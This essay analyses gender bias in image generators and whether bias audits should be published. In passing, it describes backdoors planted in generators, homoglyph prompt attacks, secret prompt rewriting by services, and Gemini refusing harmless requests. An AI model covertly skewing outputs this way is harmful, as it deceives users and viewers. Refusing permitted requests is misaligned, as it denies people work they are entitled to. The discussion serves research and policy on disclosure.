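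Friedrich and colleagues set the odds to 50% and made 250 images for each of about 150 occupations. They split the occupations into those with more women in the training data and those with more men. In both groups, the median share of women fell between 46% and 54%, the range they had defined as fair.

Friedrich and colleagues write that the method can shift a bias in any direction, and they mention a 70/30 split as an alternative to an equal one. They also show a row of firefighters whom the tool has turned from men into women. A user who wanted only men would get them by the same process with a different setting.

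They write that the tool "faces the dual-use dilemma" because a malicious user could amplify a bias or make the output less diverse, and they call for ways to detect such use. They also defend some deliberate skews, such as that of an advertiser who might temporarily show more of an under-represented group to draw attention to discrimination. They don't recommend any particular proportion and leave that choice to society and politics.

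Friedrich and colleagues mostly describe a user who adjusts their own pictures, but they also suggest building the tool into commercial services. A table would list the prompts that need correcting, and the service would adjust them automatically. A company could secretly fill in the same table with the opposite instructions. It would then have much the same power over its users' pictures as the attacker in the backdoor study, without altering any training data.

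### Findings and techniques

While an audit reports a tendency, Sheng, Naseh, Huang, Friedrich and their colleagues supply methods for producing a skew of the user's choice, and all four groups released code. A technique also tends to stay useful for longer than an audit's findings, which an update to the generator can make obsolete. Huang and colleagues got their module to work on several newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, and Friedrich and colleagues applied Fair Diffusion to three more.

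Some papers report a bias and also present a method or tool. Chakraborty and colleagues found that generators show women posing and men working, and they give a method for removing the difference. In the paper that presents their tool, Friedrich and colleagues also report that Stable Diffusion exaggerated the gender skew of its training images in 56% of occupations.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) is an in-between case. It describes a program that looks for prompts with biased results. These prompts are audit findings, but anyone who wants biased pictures could also use them. The paper's impact statement concedes that a malicious user with partial access to a generator could use the program this way, and calls for better monitoring of commercial systems.

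A technique can be harder to misuse than a finding, since planting a backdoor requires training a generator, while anyone can type *Buchhalter* (German for "accountant"). People who want skewed pictures for their own use gain little from either, because they can specify a gender in the prompt. The techniques matter most when someone other than the manipulator writes the prompt.

### Skewing one's own pictures and skewing other people's

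A recruiter who asks a generator for pictures of men knows what they asked for and is responsible for the resulting advertisement. Someone who tampers with the generator deceives both its users and the people who see their pictures, and can affect every user whose prompt triggers the manipulation. To do this, they have to control something between the user and the picture, such as the training data, the model file, the service that runs it, or a tool that supplies the prompts.

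An audit of prompt language is of little use to a manipulator who controls one of the first three. Naseh et al. and Huang et al. did not need a list of wordings that skew gender to build their attacks. A company that secretly rewrites its customers' prompts doesn't need one either, because it can insert the word "male".

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced a single letter in an English prompt with a character from another script that looks almost the same. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion then often drew people, clothes and buildings with features stereotypical of the culture associated with that script. The attack takes almost no effort and requires access only to the prompt. They warn that a malicious supplier of prompt tools or prompt databases could plant such characters without the user noticing.

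The researchers published a remedy along with the attack. They retrained the part of Stable Diffusion that processes the prompt, which removed nearly all of the effect with almost no loss of image quality. They also suggest that services could scan prompts for unexpected characters. They found no significant bias of this kind to begin with in a text encoder trained on about a hundred languages.

Struppek and colleagues studied cultural stereotypes, but someone could try the same thing with gender, using grammar. A supplier of German prompts could use masculine job titles throughout its library and truthfully say that this is standard usage. A scan for odd characters would find nothing, and an audit would help the supplier choose the wordings.

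Struppek and colleagues did not test gender, and Saeed and colleagues did not test hidden manipulation, so any estimate of the effect's size in practice is a guess. A prompt library would mostly contain ordinary job titles, so the modest shift Klassert and colleagues found for them in Playground v2.5 is probably a better guide than the large shift for the unusual nouns in GRAMVIS.

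## Deployed systems: who has changed gender representation, and why

The case for publishing audits would be weaker if people had used them to skew pictures, but it is hard to find out whether anyone has, because they would only need to read a paper and change the wording of a prompt. If an employer's advertisements showed only men, an outsider couldn't tell whether the employer had consulted an audit, asked for men outright or kept the first pictures generated. A company that runs a generator could search its logs for wordings from a published audit, but matches would be weak evidence of misuse, since most people who type *Buchhalter* just want a picture of an accountant.

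Incident reports don't help much either. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions, has an entry on gender and racial bias in the image generator DALL-E 2. It reproduces New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) and concerns the generator's own behaviour rather than a user exploiting it. People can only report misuse they recognise, and they can't see a shift in gender shares from a single picture, so a lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence that no misuse has occurred.

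Changes made by the companies behind the generators are much better documented. These companies can change gender representation for all their users at once, and they have described some of their changes themselves.

### How OpenAI changed the people DALL-E draws

One of OpenAI's changes was accidental. The company wanted to keep violent and sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data, so it built a filter and tested it on GLIDE, an earlier generator. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the version of GLIDE trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", and the version trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

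The filter had removed more pictures of women than of men, making the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filter itself might be biased. To compensate, it gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had made rarer. If a classifier judged an image four times as likely to come from the unfiltered data as from the filtered data, that image counted four times in training. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI was trying only to match the unfiltered data, so the reweighting restored the original skew towards male CEOs.

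In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which for gender means a roughly equal split. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change, so at most about 8% of users can have said so before it. The question combined race and gender, so the figure doesn't show how much the share of women changed. According to The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases*, results for prompts describing people became more equal.

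In the announcement, OpenAI told users when the technique applied and what it was for, but not how it worked. Users soon worked that out. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". DALL-E 2 seemed to be adding words to the prompts, and because Zhang's prompts ended mid-sentence, the added words appeared as text on the signs. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender with weights based on the world's population.

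Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute complained to the magazine that this secrecy made it hard for the public to judge how much bias the model had absorbed. Auditors have the same difficulty, because once a service rewrites prompts, an audit measures the rewriting and the image model together, and the auditor may not know which caused a result. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change a "sticking plaster" that made the output look less biased without changing the underlying culture.

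OpenAI disclosed more about DALL-E 3 than about the previous version. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in images from an early trial tended to be white, young and female. The company responded by tuning ChatGPT, which rewrites users' requests before they reach DALL-E 3, to describe more diverse people. If the tuning worked for gender, it would have raised the overall share of men, so a company's corrections don't always favour women.

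OpenAI conceded that its defaults might not match the population of "every, or even any" culture or region. It also warned that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

The correction that OpenAI launched was also weaker than others it had tested. The launched configuration scored 64.0 on an internal measure of how closely the system followed its intended behaviour, up from 60.8 before tuning. A second rewriting step raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI left it out of the initial launch because of trade-offs in speed, performance and user experience.

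### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, about three weeks after adding an image generator to its Gemini app, Google stopped it from generating images of people. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the generator to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't allow for prompts where a range was plainly wrong, such as some historical ones. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

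Raghavan wrote that users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical context, should get what they asked for. His post described the aim of the tuning and how it went wrong, but not what Google's engineers had changed. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned. A Gemini image model was generating images of people again by January 2026, when Balestri audited it.

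Both companies were reacting to a real problem. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) described image generators as prone to stereotypes and said that recent attempts to correct them had backfired, in some cases by adding diversity where it was inappropriate. People who want more correction and people who want less can both cite these problems.

### The dispute over "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the AI that federal agencies may buy, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its opening section describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of it. The leading example is an AI model, presumably Gemini, that changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and America's Founding Fathers in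 images. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions and gives priority to historical accuracy. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. An agency can end the contract of a vendor that doesn't comply and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

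The order's leading example is about pictures, but its definition of a language model covers only models that generate "natural-language responses", which leaves a gap for image generators. The Office of Management and Budget partly closed this gap in its guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies that buy image generators should use the guidance, "where practicable", to decide what documents to request. For language models, an agency must ask the vendor for basic documentation and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. It may also ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), content filter details, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

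Federal agencies have since put the policy into practice in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance in May on applying both principles. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates in October, along with a memo that called compliance mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, softened a draft AI contract clause after Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected, partly because of its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version mostly drops that term, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited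 ideological content", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors have seven days to report changes that materially increase output bias.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature. An image generator inside a chatbot might therefore fall under it, but a standalone one probably wouldn't.

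The argument has continued. In a speech on 1 December, Vice President JD Vance accused the creators of nearly every powerful model, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk", of building their progressive politics into the model's answers (webindia123, 2026: *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views*). He gave as an example the claim that the AI model Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, replied that Musk, the one developer Vance exempted, is the one who has been caught pushing his politics.

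Critics of the order doubt that it will make AI more neutral. The Brennan Center (2025) argues that it will promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies will need to satisfy the government's definition of neutrality to win contracts. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts.

The order's supporters have a strong case about the Founding Fathers, whose sex is a matter of record. A picture of "a CEO" is different because it doesn't depict a particular person whose sex could be misrepresented. An unadjusted generator isn't a neutral starting point either, because a company can greatly change how its generator represents gender through choices that aren't about gender. OpenAI's filter was meant to remove pornography and violence, but it also eliminated nearly all women from the pictures of CEOs.

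### One audit, two demands

Both sides can cite the same figures from the audit by Saeed and colleagues. For the audit's feminine nouns, DALL-E 3 drew women 53% of the time in English and 25% in German, perhaps because developers have corrected stereotypes mainly in English.

Suppose that is the reason. A campaigner for equal representation could cite the 25% as evidence that German speakers get a worse product, and demand that OpenAI extend the correction to German. An official enforcing the executive order could cite the 53% as evidence that OpenAI manipulates the representation of the sexes in English, and demand that it remove the correction. The audit supports both demands equally well, because the campaigner and the official disagree about what gender representation OpenAI should aim for.

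An agency that asks a vendor for its bias tests could receive figures much like these. The auditors might be dismayed to see their work used to undo a correction, and some would call that misuse. The officials would say they were removing a bias, and they would be acting openly.

The two sides disagree less when the prompt is simply "a person". About half the world's people are women, so an equal split also matches reality. A generator that draws mostly men or mostly women for this prompt is therefore wrong on either view. The two sides disagree more about occupations in which one sex is a small minority.

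A different kind of target might avoid the problem. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that an answer on a controversial topic is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side approves. Stray doesn't think accuracy is enough, because people can be deceived using only true facts. The proposal is about answers to questions, but a company could try it on pictures by showing sets of generated images of engineers to people who disagree about representation. The share of women that both sides approved of equally might be neither 50% nor the workforce figure. Approval might also be low on both sides, and a company would have to repeat the survey for every country and occupation it cared about.

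### Artists who reword their prompts

Knowing which words change a picture also helps people who don't want to mislead anyone. For *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists use Stable Diffusion 3. Each artist chose a subject they expected the generator to stereotype or censor, described the picture they had in mind, and then generated up to ten images to try to get it.

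One artist asked for a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono and got an anime image. She guessed that the word "kimono" had caused this and replaced it with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume". The new picture was realistic, but she thought the girl looked Chinese or Vietnamese. Another artist asked for "a female AI research expert" and got polished young white women who seemed to be posing for an advertisement, much like the posing firefighters Chakraborty and colleagues found. Adding "No white person", "No pretty face" and "No glasses" didn't remove those features. When she asked for a Japanese researcher, it was dark outside the office, which she took as a stereotype about overwork in Japan.

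De Groote and Riccio call this last effect a secondary bias, where avoiding one stereotype introduces another. A third artist had a similar problem when trying to generate a tired café owner. The blonde versions smiled and posed anyway, while the Gambian and Latin American versions looked serious and busy with work.

These artists tried different words until the picture changed, as a manipulator would do with an audit. They had no reason to hide it, and they wanted to get away from a stereotype. A published list of trigger words might have saved them several attempts. But they worked by trial and error, not from research papers, so the study is better evidence that legitimate users want this knowledge than that they get it from published audits. The study is also small and covers one generator on one website, and the artists were deliberately looking for problems.

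Their difficulties are a little reassuring about misuse. If an artist who knows exactly what she wants can't remove a pair of glasses, someone trying to skew gender through subtle wording will probably get side effects too. De Groote and Riccio conclude that prompts alone can't fix the problem and that developers have to change the models.

### Telling correction from manipulation

Companies, attackers and artists all change who appears in pictures, and most people would judge them differently. That might depend on the direction of the change, whether users know about it, and whether they can override it. The planted backdoor that made Stable Diffusion draw more women professors is a useful comparison for the two company cases.

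| Change | Direction | What users were told | Whether users could override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, July 2022 | Towards the world's population | When it applied and why, but not how | Yes, by specifying race and gender |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Towards a range of people, even where history ruled it out | Google explained it after the failure | In principle, but the model refused some requests |
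| Backdoor for professors | Closer to an equal split | Nothing | They had no reason to try |

The direction of a change in gender representation does not reliably show whether it is manipulation. The backdoor attack was a deception even though it brought the share of women closer to half. Whether a change corrects a skew also depends on the reference. A company that raises women's share to half in pictures of a mostly male occupation corrects a skew relative to an equal split, but creates one relative to the workforce. Direction is more useful when a change makes things worse by almost any standard, as the filter did for CEOs. But nobody at OpenAI intended that result, so it was a mistake and not manipulation.

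Whether users know about the change is a better test. The researchers who planted the backdoor designed it to go unnoticed, while OpenAI announced its technique. The announcement was incomplete, though, because a user whose picture included a sign reading "FEMALE" couldn't tell that OpenAI had added the word to the prompt. OpenAI could have avoided this by showing the rewritten prompt next to the picture.

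The executive order also relies on openness, despite its language about DEI. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. On a plain reading, a company could still show equal numbers of men and women by default for "engineer" if users could easily find out about it. Officials might read the order more strictly, given its opening section.

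Telling users about a change doesn't inform the people who see the finished pictures. An agency may have all the vendor's documents, but a citizen who picks up its leaflet knows nothing about them. Disclosure also doesn't make a change right. If a ministry announced that its schoolbooks would show only male scientists, it would deceive nobody, but few people outside the ministry would call the change a correction.

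Letting users override a change protects those whose needs differ from the default. OpenAI's technique did not alter prompts that already specified race and gender, and Raghavan endorsed the same rule for Gemini. But users can't override a change they don't know about, so this test depends on the previous one. An override also protects only the person writing the prompt. A recruiter making a job advertisement can override a balanced default to show only men, and the applicants who see it have no say.

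Secrecy is therefore the main difference between manipulation and correction. A hidden change is manipulation even if many people would welcome its effect on the output. An open change that users can override may still be a bad one, and whoever makes it has to defend the reference they chose. Users also need a way to check that a company's disclosures are complete. In 2022, Zhang and other outsiders did this with a few odd prompts about signs and shared what they found.

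## The argument for disclosure and the argument for restraint

The discovery that OpenAI was adding words to prompts seems hard to misuse. An auditor who finds that *Doktor* makes a generator draw more men has a harder decision about whether to publish, because anyone who wants more men in their images can use the word to get them. Whether publishing does more good than harm depends on who learns something from the finding and what they can do with it.

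Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed a general framework for disclosure decisions after a dispute over the text generator GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws. They said that attackers would get the knowledge anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether those arguments hold for AI research. They consider only the effect on deliberate misuse and set aside other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so a finding could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

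### Who gains from a publication

Publication helps an attacker only if it gives them something they would not otherwise have had. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that an attacker would have gained without the publication, either by discovering it alone or by hearing it from other attackers. The attacker must also be able to use the finding. That depends on whether they read research, whether the paper contains everything they need, and whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by learning from a detector's design how to evade it.

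Defenders may also know about the problem already, or be unable to act on it. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many people start working on a solution after the disclosure, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every visitor with one change. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

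People of middling ability gain most from a publication, because those with too little ability can't use the finding and those with a lot would have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". It extends upwards if only a handful of scientists could have made the discovery, and downwards if the publication includes code that a beginner can run. A new idea is therefore useful even to experts, while ready-made code mostly helps less capable people, since experts could have rebuilt it from the paper.

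Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts part of this reasoning into a formula. Commey's subject is the release of whole AI models, but the formula also works as a definition of the uplift from a finding:

uplift = q × e^(−λt)

q is how useful the publication is to a person, λ is the rate at which they would otherwise acquire an adequate substitute, and t is the time in years. The second factor is the chance that they would still have no substitute at time t. For someone who would need six months on average to find one (λ = 2), about 14% of the publication's usefulness is left after a year. For someone who would never have looked (λ = 0), all of it is left.

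Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch the way they patch software. When criminals used generated speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody wants to give up. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which are likely to have discovered the problem without help.

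But this argument is about tools that people deliberately misuse. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe treat unintended harms separately, giving the example of a text generator that produces sexist passages although nobody wants it to. The danger there comes from a defect in the technology, so researchers can fix the defect instead of trying to protect society from the technology's users. They can fix it after publication or delay publication until it is fixed.

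Gender skew mostly does harm without anyone exploiting it, which strengthens the case for disclosure. A generator that draws men for *Doktor* skews pictures every day, whether or not anyone knows about it, so harm is already occurring while the findings are withheld. An unknown software flaw, by contrast, usually does no damage until somebody exploits it.

### Applying the framework to prompt language

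Others could easily discover independently that masculine nouns raise the share of men. Saeed and colleagues spent only $1,980 on their entire study. The trick can be explained in one sentence, so manipulators could easily pass it on. Few recruiters read computational linguistics papers, though some might read a news story about one.

The Goldilocks zone for this finding is therefore narrow. Nearly anyone who can type *Buchhalter* can also try another word and compare the pictures. The people in the zone lack time or curiosity rather than skill. Some have never thought about grammar. Others, such as the supplier of a prompt library, might want dozens of inconspicuous wordings for several generators and would rather not test them all. The value of the finding to them (q) is small if they could just as well ask for men outright, and larger if they need to hide what they are doing.

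Researchers could measure this uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with a baseline such as internet access alone. Researchers could similarly ask two groups to produce all-male sets of pictures using prompts that a reviewer would accept as neutral, and give only one group the audit's published results. If both groups did equally well, the worry about concealment would mostly disappear.

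How much a published audit helps defenders depends largely on what the companies already know. OpenAI found a skew towards young, white women in DALL-E 3 before most users had access to it, so it was clearly checking for bias. But if developers have concentrated on English, as Saeed and colleagues suspect, they could learn something new from an audit in German or Russian.

A company can partly correct the bias by rewriting prompts or steering the image during generation, but no technical fix can determine what share of the images generated for *Doktor* should show women.

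How many users a fix reaches depends on where the generator runs. DALL-E 3 runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could correct it for every user at once, which would also stop manipulators from exploiting the bias. A company that offers its model for download can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Some people will keep the old version because they like the skew, and others because they never hear about the update. The finding can be misused for as long as those copies work. Publishing an audit of a hosted service is therefore easier to defend than publishing the same audit of a generator that people run on their own computers.

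Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism about publishing AI research applies only partly to these audits. A company can fix the generator but not people's habit of treating an ordinary job title as a neutral request, which manipulators exploit when they use grammar to disguise their intent.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives a more general case for restraint. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Others come from an idea alone, because a capable person can work out the details. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", where the information is already public but drawing attention to it makes someone more likely to use it.

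The attention hazard weakens the defense that people could already misuse a generator without the audit. An adversary has to search among many ways to do harm, and publicity about a promising one shortens the search. An audit that attracts attention could give the idea of hiding a skew in ordinary wording to people who would not have thought of it.

Bostrom sketches a possible policy of restraint in which universities would give up their unconditional commitment to the pursuit of truth and consider which areas of knowledge to promote, leave alone or even impede. Scholars tend to think their own field deserves promotion, so less prejudiced outsiders would take part in these decisions. The same concern applies to ethics statements, because the people who judge publishing to be the lesser risk also need the publication.

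Bostrom also gives the opposing case and does not choose between the two. In many cases, he writes, "the best response is no response", because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests. Suppression can also backfire, as when the British government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* and turned a rather dull book into a bestseller. Bostrom thinks that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness is that exceptions can weaken the norm of reporting findings truthfully.

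Restraint is most attractive for research on germs and bombs, where one misuse could kill a great many people. A skewed set of pictures can do real harm, for instance by discouraging women from applying for a job, but the harm is smaller and usually easier to undo. Bostrom's catalogue of hazards gives auditors a reason to think before publishing. However, he does not estimate how common or serious the hazards are, so auditors cannot use it to decide how much weight to give the risk. He also notes that partial information is sometimes the problem, in which case the remedy is to provide more. Struppek and colleagues did this when they published a correction along with their attack using lookalike letters.

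### Publishing compared with ignoring

Saeed and colleagues defend disclosure only briefly, but their argument seems to go as follows. In widely used generators, the apparent gender of the people depicted varies with the language of the prompt. If researchers keep quiet about this, nobody able to correct the skew will examine it, and it will continue. That would do more harm than the misuse that publication would make possible, so researchers should publish.

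The evidence for the effect is good, though its size is uncertain, and the comparison of harms might well come out as the researchers expect. The weak point is the assumption that the only alternative to publishing is ignoring the effect. Researchers have already examined it by the time they write an ethics statement, and they could tell the companies privately, wait a few months, or publish the results without the word lists. Even if full publication is better than silence, it isn't necessarily better than these options.

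Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arranges such options in a four-level "disclosure ladder". Researchers can publish everything, publish with sensitive parts removed, share those parts only with vetted outsiders, or announce that the material exists and release it later. A committee that includes an independent reviewer would decide what to withhold. It would have to write a threat model, describing who might misuse the material and how, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. Its members would sign a public record of the decision, which others could challenge. Navaie is concerned with potentially catastrophic AI failures, and a full committee would be excessive for most gender audits. But writing down a threat model and a review date would take an hour and would improve on an ethics statement that says only that the benefits outweigh the risks.

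Some researchers argue for disclosure but still withhold part of their work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts can influence AI search, defends publication partly by arguing that withholding the measurements would leave researchers, developers and policymakers without evidence of how serious the problem is. The researchers nevertheless refuse to release their templates for generating the posts. Their argument supports publishing the measurements but not releasing tools that make the manipulation easier.

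A gender audit has less to withhold. Its closest equivalent to an attack tool is the list of nouns, and a manipulator could compile a similar list with a dictionary and a language model, much as Saeed and colleagues did. Because the list and the prompt templates are public, anyone can check them for flaws. Without them, readers would have had to take the headline figure on trust. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports support among workshop participants for sharing general insights widely and restricting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. For this kind of audit, that would hide the details other researchers need to find mistakes.

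Delay helps only if the company fixes the problem before manipulators discover it. Commey derives the chance of this for an AI model that the developer gives to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone, and the same reasoning fits an audit that the researchers send to the company first:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which the company deploys a fix, λ is the rate at which manipulators discover the effect on their own, and τ is the length of the delay in years. Suppose, for illustration, that on average the company takes six months (μ = 2) and manipulators take two years (λ = 0.5). A three-month delay then has a 37% chance of working, and a one-year delay has a 73% chance. If manipulators need only three months on average (λ = 4), a three-month delay has a 26% chance, and no delay has more than a 33% chance. Publishing an effect that is easy to discover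 therefore does less harm, but delaying publication is also less useful.

Commey's central point is that withholding something holds back only those who have no other way to get it. A large advertising firm can test hundreds of wordings, while a teacher making worksheets has no reason to suspect that grammar matters. Withholding audit findings for a long time would therefore mostly keep the teacher uninformed. Commey warns that this doesn't settle the question, because releasing something can also attract casual misusers who would never have looked for it.

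### What private notice leaves out

Telling the company first is standard practice for software flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, want to adapt this practice to AI flaws, including bias, which often falls outside the security definition of a vulnerability. They agree that the company deserves a chance to fix the problem, but they also write that if a model is biased against a group, members of that group and users need to know so that they can change how they use the model. A private report helps them only if the company acts on it or passes it on.

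Reporting bias only to the company does little for regulators. An official who relies on the company's own bias tests won't learn what outsiders have privately reported. The company may also dismiss a valid report. Cattell and colleagues point out that it can claim the system is working within its normal error rates, and outsiders often can't check. If the company fixes a hosted model, nobody can reproduce the original problem, so without a publication there may be no public evidence that it existed.

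Some findings also have no obvious recipient. Saeed and colleagues found the effect of masculine nouns in generators from three companies, and it may well exist in others they did not test. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting problems with AI systems and found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same problem probably affects several models. Anyone who finds a problem in many models has to notify each company separately, usually on a different form.

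Their own tool would remove much of the paperwork, because it lets a researcher send one report to many developers and public databases. But a report can't reach a company that won't train its first image generator until next year, and no single company is responsible for a pattern that comes partly from the German language. Notifying developers privately is a good reason to delay publishing an effect like this for a short time, but it is a poor substitute for publication.

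### Do the people affected have a claim to know?

The finding is of most practical use to the people who write the prompts. A German-speaking designer who learns that *Ingenieur* produces mostly pictures of men can count the people in the pictures, try another generator, or ask for women in half the prompts. Without the finding, the designer may mistake the skewed pictures for a fair sample.

Shevlane and Dafoe are wary of this kind of argument, noting that "let the users decide for themselves" stops sounding empowering if users are left with a problem that has no good solution. Here users have a fairly good solution, which is to name the gender in the prompt, since generators nearly always comply. Correcting the bias should be the developer's job, but users are better off knowing about it.

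A woman who sees AI-generated pictures in a job advertisement benefits from a published audit only if somebody else acts on it, such as a journalist, a regulator or the employer. She may also have a claim to the findings that doesn't depend on any benefit, because she has an interest in knowing whether a widely used product leaves people like her out of its pictures.

Viewers are also the people a manipulator would harm. An audit can help women if the developer corrects the skew and hurt the same women if a recruiter exploits it, so their interests don't all favour publication. Researchers could ask some of them before deciding whether to publish, which would also answer Bostrom's complaint about scholars who judge their own field.

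Any right to know extends only to information people can use. Users need to know which products change the gender of the people they depict depending on the language used, in which direction and by roughly how much, but not which ways of excluding women from images raise the least suspicion.

### If somebody else would publish anyway

Researchers sometimes say that it hardly matters whether they publish, because another group would soon publish the same result or because the paper adds little to earlier work. This is plausible for audits of prompt language. Friedrich and colleagues published on gender and language in image generators before Saeed and colleagues did, and Klassert and colleagues followed.

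Shevlane and Dafoe still reject the excuse that other researchers would publish the finding anyway. They count it in favour of publishing if attackers could discover the finding themselves, but where other researchers are concerned, they think each researcher should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The distinction makes sense because a researcher can't change what attackers are able to discover, whereas other researchers face the same choice and can follow the same rule. If five groups find a dangerous result and each publishes because the other four will, the result comes out even though all five might have preferred to keep it quiet.

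Each researcher decides only about their own paper, and if the other four groups are certain to publish, the fifth protects nobody by holding back. But researchers are seldom certain what their competitors will do, and they have a motive to overestimate the chance that the others will publish.

For ordinary audits, a field-wide rule in favour of publishing measurements seems much better than no publication at all. Without published audits, the public would depend on companies to describe their own products, and each new generator would reach users without any outside check.

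A rule of publishing everything is harder to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to judge a line of research by where it is heading, because later work may remove the weaknesses that make a single paper look harmless. Most nouns in GRAMVIS are too odd to be useful for deception. But researchers have already built programs that search automatically for prompts with biased results, and someone could use one to look for ordinary job titles that shift gender without attracting notice. A regularly updated list of those titles for each new generator would be much more useful for hiding bias than for finding it.

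### A break-even example

An example with invented numbers makes the comparison between unintended skew and added misuse easier to follow. It shows only how the answer depends on the assumptions.

Suppose a hosted generator makes 10 million pictures a year from German job titles, and the share of men is 10 percentage points above the auditor's reference distribution. To match the reference, one million of those pictures would have to show a woman instead of a man. Suppose also that a fix would correct half of them, and that publishing the audit raises the chance of a fix by 5 percentage points. Publishing would then reduce the expected number of these pictures by 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 25,000 a year.

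On the other side, suppose that 20 people misuse the audit to skew 100 pictures each, which they would not otherwise have done. Deliberate skew in something like a job advertisement may be worse than accidental skew, so each of these pictures counts ten times. The added misuse is 20 × 100 × 10 = 20,000, and publishing is still better than silence by 5,000.

The break-even point is the increase in the chance of a fix at which the two sides are equal:

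Δp* = (m × k × w) / (r × S)

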